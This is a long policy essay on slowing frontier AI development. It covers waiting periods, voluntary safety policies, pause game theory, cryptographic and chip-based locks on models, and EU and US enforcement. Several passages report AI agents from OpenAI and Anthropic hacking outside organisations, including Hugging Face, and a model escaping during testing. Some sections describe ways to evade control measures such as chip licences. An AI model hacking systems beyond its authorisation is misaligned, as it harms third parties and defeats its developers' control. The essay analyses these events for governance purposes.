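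Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control, and that nothing advances during each wait. Anthropic's rule would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. At 4.7 days per generation, the delay would be only 28 days. He also objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait but won't adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

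His calculation treats the wait purely as a delay, but the wait's value depends more on what Anthropic does if it finds a fault during that time. Two weeks may be enough to repeat standard tests, but they leave little time to investigate a surprising result, and the company has not promised to extend the wait whenever one appears.

### What counts as capability research

Amodei describes AI's role in building AI as a spectrum. At one end, models have for years written code that filters training data and made the calculations on AI chips more efficient. At the other end, a future model might build its successor without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic's rule needs a cutoff between the two, and much ordinary programming falls close to it. Code that makes a training program run 10% faster lets the company train a more capable model on the same chips, even if the programmer only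 wanted to fix a bug.

The exemption for safety work is just as hard to apply. A method for catching a model's mistakes makes the model safer but also better at long tasks. Staff could describe many projects as either safety or capability work, and would have a reason to choose whichever description lets them start sooner.

A rule about which systems the new model can access would be easier to check than one about what it is used for. The developer would list the code, data and computing clusters that feed into future models, and block the new model's access to all of them during the wait. Safety teams could apply for exceptions in writing. The block would also stop some harmless bug fixes, but that seems acceptable for two weeks.

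Even then, the new model could influence its successor in other ways. A researcher could ask it for ideas in an ordinary conversation, or use its answers to train an older model that is exempt from the wait. The developer could also use an early copy of the model before training officially ends. The wait should therefore cover every copy from the same training run and everything those copies produce.

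Outsiders would probably never notice if a company broke a rule against using its model for capability research, because the model, the research and the staff are all inside the company. Unusually fast progress afterwards would be weak evidence of a breach, since a good idea could also cause it. The best evidence would be the company's logs of who used the model and for what. If 2% of the logged tasks broke the rule, an evaluator who read 100 at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.2% did, the chance would be 18%. These estimates hold only if the logs are complete and the evaluator recognises every sampled task that involves capability research.

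Evaluators inside the company could make such checks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But thezvi thinks developers have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. These logs may be especially hard for evaluators to get, because the methods for building the next model are among a company's most valuable secrets.

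### How voluntary brakes loosen

Anthropic once promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical article, the company now must pause only if its leaders judge both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the danger is material. Semafor likewise reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

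Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This is plausible if the careful developer's customers and researchers move to careless ones. But a company can nearly always find a rival that is close behind, and Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

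No rule required the November delay, which complicates this criticism. A developer can still show restraint under a weaker policy, but rivals and governments cannot count on that restraint.

A company can also relax a requirement just before it has to meet it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced the protections its policy calls ASL-3. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* points out that about a week earlier, the company had narrowed its standard for protecting model weights from its own employees. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was less sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees could get such access.

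The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

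These conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards secretly, but still allow it to weaken them a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a rival's stop 90%, OpenAI could lower its own to 91% and still be stricter. Nine times as many attacks would then succeed against its model. The condition about overall risk might forbid this, but OpenAI would decide whether it does.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, but it does little to fix these weaknesses. Its outside auditors and board committees deal only with the companies' internal controls. The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. Scripps News notes that Amodei's November proposals go further, with mandatory testing, risk assessments for models in internal use and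 measures against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

An auditor can still expose a broken promise if the promise was precise. Companies could make it harder to loosen a policy by publishing each change 90 days before it takes effect and by keeping the old rules for any model already in training. These steps wouldn't stop a determined company from loosening its policy, but they would prevent it from rewriting a limit in the same week it reaches that limit.

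### The race between developers

Two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and a higher number is better for that developer.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same holds for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together.

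Trust alone does not solve the problem, because A gains a point by continuing even if A is certain that B will pause. OpenAI's position is harder still, because it says it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

A conditional promise removes the temptation if each side can check the other. Suppose each developer pauses only as long as the other does. A developer that secretly continues gets 4 if nobody notices, but only 1 if the other finds out and resumes at once. If the chance of discovery is d, cheating is worth

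4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

Keeping the promise is worth 3, so cheating is worth less if d, the chance of discovery, is greater than 1/3. The chance must be higher if discovery takes months, because the cheater gains a lead in the meantime. If there is no way to check, d is zero and the promise changes nothing.

Developers also meet more than once, since each new model raises the question again. If a breach ends all cooperation, a developer that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while one that keeps its promise gets 3 each time. When c is the chance that another round follows, keeping the promise is better if

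3 / (1 − c) > 4 + c / (1 − c)

This simplifies to c > 1/3. Promises would therefore hold while developers expect the race to go on for years, but would fail once one developer believes its next model will give it a permanent lead, because it no longer expects another round. A developer might believe this about a self-improving model, so a voluntary waiting period is least reliable for the kind of model that most needs one.

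Agreement is harder with more competitors, because any one of them can restart the race. Competition law can also forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. But he thinks AI is advancing too quickly to wait for new laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his call for companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime.

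The payoffs in the table are open to dispute. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which a company's responsible practices attract employees and customers until its rivals copy them. He says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Pausing would become the better choice if its effect on reputation were worth more than one point. But a rival's gain of a year's lead may easily offset that, and Amodei is chief executive of a company that benefits from his argument.

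The payoffs also change if continuing alone is dangerous for the developer itself. If A gets only 2 instead of 4 by continuing alone, because its model might escape its control, A prefers to pause as long as B does. There are then two stable outcomes, one where both pause and one where both continue, and each developer should pause if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to. Much of the disagreement about whether a pause can work is therefore about how dangerous the next models are.

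Häggström thinks a developer should stop even if no rival does. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, and he supports a proposal called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". In the game, a developer that pauses alone gets 0 and leaves the other free to continue. SURA can succeed only if stopping changes those conditions, for example by persuading the public to demand a law or other companies' employees to refuse to go on. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against the proposal, and thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended it against him. The 2026 pauses offer little evidence either way, because each was short and its developer always intended to resume.

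### The case against pausing

Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe development is possible. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development wasn't possible. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time.

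Delay can lead to more deaths if AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei hopes. For a disease that kills a million people a year, postponing a cure by six weeks would mean about 115,000 more deaths. The postponement would save lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by more than 1.2 percentage points. Most proposed pauses would do less harm than this example suggests, because scientists could keep using existing models during a halt to training, but a pause still has to reduce risk to be worthwhile.

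Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers by studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

The national argument depends on how large the American lead is. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by the leading company would use up 12% to 23% of that lead if no other American developer were close behind. A 90-day waiting period that delays each model generation by 30 days would use up a six-month lead in about six generations, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. thezvi believes the lead is larger than Amodei does and that the United States has other ways to protect it. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei supports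 some of these, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China.

A pause can also protect a lead. Anthropic is using its six-week pause partly to secure the next model's weights, and a theft could shrink the United States' lead by far more than six weeks. This is a stronger argument for a delay with a defined security task and an end date than for an open-ended halt.

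Some opponents worry more about who controls the brake than about lost time. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it, according to Freedom Bunker. The waiting period is less open to abuse than a power to stop individual models because it would apply automatically to every frontier developer, though an agency could extend it.

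Others consider slowing down far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms, and thinks restraint between countries raises the hardest questions.

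### Redirecting research

A developer can move people and computing power from capability research to safety, which slows its progress without stopping it. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior technical leaders. OpenAI also shifted resources to safety during its August pause.

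Moving researchers from capabilities to safety can have a larger effect than a short pause. If a company has 300 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers and moves 100 of them to safety, capability research shrinks by a third and safety research doubles. If output is proportional to staff, a year of this sets capability research back four months, compared with six weeks for Anthropic's delay. The company also avoids a sudden restart, when it would be under pressure to make up for lost time.

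Staff numbers become a less reliable measure of research effort as AI does more of the research. A company could move 100 people from capability research to safety and avoid any slowdown by giving the remaining capability teams more computing power for their AI agents. Outsiders would also need to know how the company divides its computing power. Even that division is uncertain, because work on making models follow instructions can count as either safety or capability research.

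Mathur reports that Anthropic now also holds back each significant algorithmic advance from training until it has assessed the effect on safety and monitorability. This could stop a method that makes a model's reasoning unreadable while other research continues. It is a much narrower brake than a pause, and the company could use it without giving up a lead. But the methods that most need checking may also be the ones that improve capabilities most, and so far Anthropic alone decides whether to use them.

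## Technical locks that enforce a decision

Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 because Anthropic obeyed a Commerce Department order. The order created a legal duty, but the servers could still have run the model without the department's consent. With a technical lock, the model needs something that only the keyholders can supply, such as a secret number that decrypts its weights or a licence that the chips check. Without it, the model does not start, even if the developer wants it to.

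An approval right written into a law or contract costs little to set up, a court can correct its misuse, and it is enough for a developer that obeys the law. A technical lock can also stop a thief, a developer that ignores an order, or a government that breaks an agreement. But it enforces a mistaken decision as strictly as a correct one, and several of the locks researchers have proposed for AI do not exist yet.

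### Splitting a key between three parties

Threshold secret sharing divides a secret among several parties so that a set number of them can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. Its simplest form uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7. Whoever divides it picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

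y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and each party receives a different point on the line.

| Party | x | 7 + 3x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 10 | (1, 10) |
| Public agency | 2 | 13, which becomes 2 | (2, 2) |
| Independent third party | 3 | 16, which becomes 5 | (3, 5) |

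Any two parties can now find the secret. Between the developer's point and the agency's, y changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The agency and the third party also find a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Between the developer's point and the third party's, y changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

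One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The developer knows that the line passes through (1, 10), but a secret of 0 fits a slope of 10, a secret of 1 fits a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the slope was chosen at random, all 11 are equally likely. A guess would be right 9% of the time in this small example, but a real key can be a number of up to 78 digits, which nobody could guess.

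### What encrypted weights can enforce

A computer can lock a model by encrypting its weights with a random key, splitting the key into shares and deleting the original key. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it. To start the model, two keyholders send their shares to a protected part of a chip, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights.

The lock controls whether the weights can be decrypted but has no effect on copies already in use. If the keyholders unlock a model for 1,000 servers on Monday and withdraw their consent on Friday, the servers still hold the decrypted weights in memory and can keep running. Anyone who copied those weights during the week no longer needs the key shares. The keyholders could require each server to renew its permission daily, but the server's own hardware or software would have to enforce that rule.

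A dishonest developer could also keep an unencrypted copy of the weights, because its own computers produce them unencrypted during training. To prevent this, the training cluster would have to encrypt the weights, using equipment that the other keyholders had inspected.

Encrypted weights are most useful against theft from storage and against a premature launch. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated model weight security as medium in technological readiness, meaning it needs significant effort before real-world use. They gave their lowest rating to locking models to specific hardware, which would make a leaked file hard to use.

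Someone who steals a model's weights also needs computers to run it. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that securing weights becomes somewhat less important if developers rely more on computing power used while a model is running. A criminal group with stolen weights might then be unable to afford the model's best performance. A government with large data centres could afford it, so the argument is weaker for the most capable thieves.

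### Chips that need a licence

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in an AI chip that restricts or reports what the chip's owner does with it. Many phones already use similar technology to run only approved operating systems and to become useless when stolen. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, lists what AI chips could do with this technology.

One option is a renewable licence. The chip contains a counter and the means to check a digital signature. An authority sends it a signed licence for a set number of operations, and the chip stops after performing them unless a new licence arrives. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need a licence for about 6 × 10²⁰ operations to run for a week. With weekly licences, the authority could stop the chip within a week by not renewing. Hourly licences would stop it sooner, but a failure at the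 licensing office could then halt every chip within an hour. If each licence needs signatures from both the company and a public agency, the model keeps running only while both consent.

The counter could take up little of the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design with 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

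Other mechanisms provide information about the chip. For example, a chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server whose location the authority knows. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Chips could also produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and computing power that went into a model.

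A third group of mechanisms restricts what the chip runs or connects to. The chip could check for a valid signature on a model's weights before loading them, so that it runs only approved models. It could also exchange data only with chips on an approved list, which would stop an owner from combining small clusters into one large enough to train a frontier model.

### Prototypes and attacks

Experts disagree about how close these chips are. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave hardware-enabled mechanisms a low readiness rating, which they use for technology without a working prototype. Aguirre believes the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version. Part of the disagreement may be about what the lock has to withstand. Unlike a phone's lock, which protects the owner from a thief, a licensing lock has to hold against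 the owner, who has the chip in their own building and may be a government with excellent laboratories.

The owner might tamper with the counter or reuse an old licence. A spy might steal the authority's signing key and issue false licences. The owner could also disguise training as ordinary use of a model, or divide a large training run into many small jobs that each stay below the limit.

How far an attack spreads matters more than whether it works once. If a technician needs a day to disable the lock on one chip, 100 technicians would need 1,000 days for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. A software flaw that anyone can exploit remotely could unlock all 100,000 in an afternoon. The authority therefore needs a way to repair the lock's software, but attackers could also use the repair channel to reach every chip.

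### Replacing the chips that already exist

A lock on new chips does not affect chips already in data centres. If locked chips take two years to reach the market and each chip lasts five years, the last unlocked ones will wear out seven years after the decision to add locks.

Their share of all AI computing power would shrink faster than that. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that total computing power will grow tenfold within two years. If every new chip had a lock from the start, the old ones would provide only 10% of the total by then, but they could still carry out any training run they can today.

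A cheaper step is to slow the connections between existing chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), large training runs link thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a few dozen to a few hundred chips can run a model efficiently. The blog post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with ones that carry 100 megabytes per second.

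The new cables would be limited to 100 megabytes per second, 4,000 times slower than the old ones. If the racks have to exchange 2 terabytes after each training step, the transfer would take 5.6 hours instead of 5 seconds. Text needs far less capacity. At 4 bytes per token, the new cables could still carry 25 million tokens per second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such limits as highly feasible within one to two years, because inspectors and cameras can confirm how the chips are connected. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken these limits. If racks exchanged results only once every 100 steps, the delay per step would fall from 5.6 hours to 3.3 minutes.

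### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause in frontier training. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train models and instead make inference-only chips, which only run finished models. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. The chips could also block any model that had not passed agreed safety standards.

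The pause would last about ten years. Governments would first halt production of training-capable chips, then find and register existing ones and monitor their use. Owners would phase out these chips as factories produced more inference-only chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by three of the co-authors, adds that some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and transparent research.

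The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can verify that the other has paused. It also relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing them, and ASML depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. If one of the two powers openly refused, co-author William Fithian thinks others could slow that country down, but imposing a pause would be much harder.

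The plan also assumes that governments can find the existing chips. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) reports an analysis he co-authored suggesting that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them. Fithian argues that expensive chips leave manufacturing, sales and tax records. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, which would be hard to disguise as other work. But he says the tools for verifying how owners use their chips are still in development.

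A simple kind of inference-only chip already exists. The start-up Taalas permanently etches the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, into its HC1 chip. According to *Hardwired*, an article on the company, Taalas claims the chip produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published an independent test when the article came out.

Such chips become outdated when a better model appears, which limits their appeal today. A pause would remove much of this disadvantage. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) presents a research design for larger models and envisages a new version of the chip each year.

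Permanent weights also make faults harder to repair. If an approved model turns out to help with a new kind of attack, its developer cannot retrain the copies already etched into chips. The HC1 has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. A developer could use an adapter to correct a fault, but an attacker might use one to remove the model's safeguards. A chip that accepts only signed adapters would allow repairs and block an attacker's adapters, as long as the signing key stayed secret.

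### Could the pause last ten years?

The answer depends heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose the world has 20 million training-capable chips and governments find 99.9% of them. That leaves 20,000, a fifth of the number Fithian estimates Astra required, so a similar training run would take 20 to 30 months instead of four to six.

If better methods each year halved the computing power needed for training, the same 20,000 chips could repeat Astra's training in its original time after a little over two years. After ten years they could train a model with about 200 times as much effective computing power as Astra had. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that one group holds all the missing chips, that none wears out and that research continues at the same pace without large experiments. The Mint article says the length of the pause depends on gains in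 training efficiency.

Stopping production also addresses a weakness in pauses that let computing power keep growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which examines a different pause plan, finds that as computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, even if it starts no closer. For example, if its computing power doubles every year, a secret training run that would have taken 12 months at the start of the pause would take three months if begun two years later.

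More inference may partly make up for less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts or reasons at greater length. Inference-only chips would make both cheaper. They could also generate the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning, so hidden training chips would only have to do the weight updates, and fewer of them would be needed. A pause on training would therefore need limits on which models these chips may run, and possibly on how much they may run them.

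The hardwired design addresses Amodei's objection that a pause is infeasible, but better chips cannot settle his other one, that a pause is undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with both. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

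The Mint article acknowledges several other problems. Policymakers may lose patience, the count of existing chips may be incomplete, and regulators would have to monitor chip factories strictly. A pause could also turn the developers of today's best models into privileged monopolists, because no newcomer could train a better one. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

### Opening dangerous functions to verified users

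Stopping a whole model also stops its harmless uses. With tiered access, most people can use the model but only verified users get its dangerous functions. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a simple form of this. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes deciding access separately for each answer.

Filters that read only the text of a request cannot reliably judge its purpose. Someone who wants to modify a virus can ask which features of its surface proteins human antibodies recognise, a question that a vaccine researcher might also ask. In Wybitul's design, a classifier assigns the model's answer to a risk category, and the system then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category.

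He suggests starting with two tiers. Everyday questions and general programming would require no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an organisational email address and confirmation from someone authorised at the institution. The system would refuse these requests from unverified users and tell them which credentials are missing. It would log its answers to verified users for later audits, and would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

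In borderline cases the system would answer first and review the exchange later. This avoids annoying ordinary users, but the review cannot take back a dangerous answer. Because dangerous requests are rare, the classifier would also raise many false alarms, as happens in tests of whole models. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests belong in the restricted tier, and the classifier sorts 99% of each group correctly. It will flag 990 restricted requests and 9,990 ordinary ones, so 91% of the requests for which it demands credentials should not have needed them.

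Wybitul also proposes building the classifier into the model. Training would concentrate knowledge of a subject such as virology in a small module, and the system would check the user's credentials whenever the model activated that module. A separate monitor may miss material that a more capable model can interpret, but with this design the model's own use of the knowledge would trigger the check. The approach has shown promise in smaller models, but researchers still need to test it on large ones.

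Wybitul acknowledges that tiered access reduces privacy and is unequal, since a capable researcher without an institution could be denied access. Thieves can also take over verified users' accounts, and verified users can misuse the model themselves. Tiered access helps mainly against dangers that come from particular users, and only while the developer controls the weights.

### Lost keys and coerced keyholders

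Dividing a key makes it harder to steal but can make it easier to lose. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 2% chance per year of losing their share and a 2% chance per year of having it stolen.

| Arrangement | Nobody can open the lock | A thief can open the lock |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 2% |
| Both of two shares | 4% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three shares | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring both of two shares gives the best protection against theft, but one lost share locks the weights permanently. A developer that spent billions of dollars training a model would be tempted to keep a secret spare copy, which would defeat the lock. Two-of-three sharing greatly reduces this risk. Losing a signing key for chip licences could be worse, because every chip that depended on it would stop working when its current licence ran out. Chips should therefore recognise a backup key from the day they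 leave the factory.

Keyholders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, they could add 5x to the line, which gives 7 + 8x modulo 11 and new shares of (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 9). The secret is still 7. A thief who has the old share (1, 10) and later steals the new share (2, 1) would wrongly calculate the secret as 8. If the keyholders replace their shares regularly and destroy the old ones, a thief has to obtain two shares between one change and the next.

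With two-of-three key sharing, coercing one keyholder is not enough to open the lock or keep it closed. But if all three keyholders are in the same country, its government may be able to pressure two of them at once. Placing a share abroad reduces this risk, though it gives a foreign government influence over the model. The lock could also delay each approval by 24 hours to give a threatened keyholder time to raise the alarm.

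### One switch for all AI computing

An authority that licenses every AI chip could shut down a dangerous model whose developer refuses to obey. It could also shut down a newspaper, a political opponent's campaign or another country's hospitals if they used the same chips. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to develop the ability to halt AI, acknowledge that such measures would significantly expand international governmental authority. They argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and may not work at all.

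Keep the Future Human proposes applying the rules only to large clusters and a few major companies. The authority would receive usage measurements but have no direct access to data or models, and outsiders could inspect the reporting software. Aguirre still expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He also concedes that faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller clusters under a fixed limit, and eventually perhaps single chips. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers but think controls might have to cover them if dangerous training became cheap enough.

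If a licence needs signatures from any k of n keyholders, the chips stop only when at least n − k + 1 of them refuse to sign. If there are two keyholders and both must sign, either can shut down every chip alone. A shutdown takes two refusals when two of three must sign, and three when three of five must sign. Requiring more refusals protects users from a single hostile official but makes an emergency stop slower to arrange.

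How the switch works also affects what an attacker can do with it. If chips obey a remote shutdown command, someone who steals the necessary keys can disable them all at once. If chips instead stop only when their licences expire, the attacker has to block renewals until then, which gives the authority time to respond. Separate signing keys for different regions would also limit how many chips one theft or one government could affect.

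## Enforcing the rules in law and across borders

Until technical locks are ready, a brake on a frontier model depends on the law. Officials need the legal power to examine a model and stop it, a penalty that costs the developer more than obeying would, and a way to find out when a developer breaks the rules. Even then, a national law has little power over developers in other countries.

### The European Commission's powers

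The European Union's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

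*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask for safeguards if its evaluation has raised a serious concern about systemic risk. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

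The Commission therefore needs nobody else's consent to demand a model's withdrawal. But Article 93 does not let it switch a model off, so if a developer refuses, the main sanction is a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million.

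The Commission can impose the fine for breaking the Act's rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a requested measure. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must let the developer respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

So far the Commission has only requested information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office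 considered them insufficient.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, who wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said a formal investigation could follow. The Commission does not appear to have found a breach or imposed a fine since then.

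### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, but that legal experts still doubt the Act applies to the summer's incidents. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official disagrees, accepting that the rules do not apply during testing but saying they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

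Another reason the Hugging Face attack may fall under the Act is that one of the models involved was already public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI launched Sol on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident within the Act, including what the internal model did.

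An attack by internal models alone would be harder to cover, so the Commission's powers are least certain over internal deployment, where a developer may be using its most capable model. If the Court of Justice rejects the official's interpretation, lawmakers would have to amend the Act to close this gap.

### The gap in American federal law

No federal law requires a frontier developer to test its models, report incidents or obtain approval before release. Officials have relied on voluntary reviews and on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as the export controls behind the Fable 5 order.

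The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic rests partly on a 2018 law about "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. LawAI reports that a federal appeals court in Washington has upheld the ban by two votes to one. The law covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that this did not require bad intentions. Anthropic has asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case.

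If the ruling stands, the government could use the same law to pressure any supplier whose model refuses certain tasks. But this power affects only what the government and its contractors buy, so it cannot take a dangerous model away from the public. The power could also discourage developers from building in their own restrictions.

Prosecutors might use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, when a developer's agents break into other systems. LawAI considers it plausible that the Act applies, but notes that courts would have to decide whose intent counts when no person ordered the attack. It wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly let their agents gain unauthorised access.

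The AI measures most likely to pass in December concern chips. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them. These measures would slow foreign developers but not American ones.

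Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. She has published a summary but not the full text, so the bill is more likely to matter in the next Congress than in this one.

### State laws and federal preemption

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report "critical safety incidents", with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

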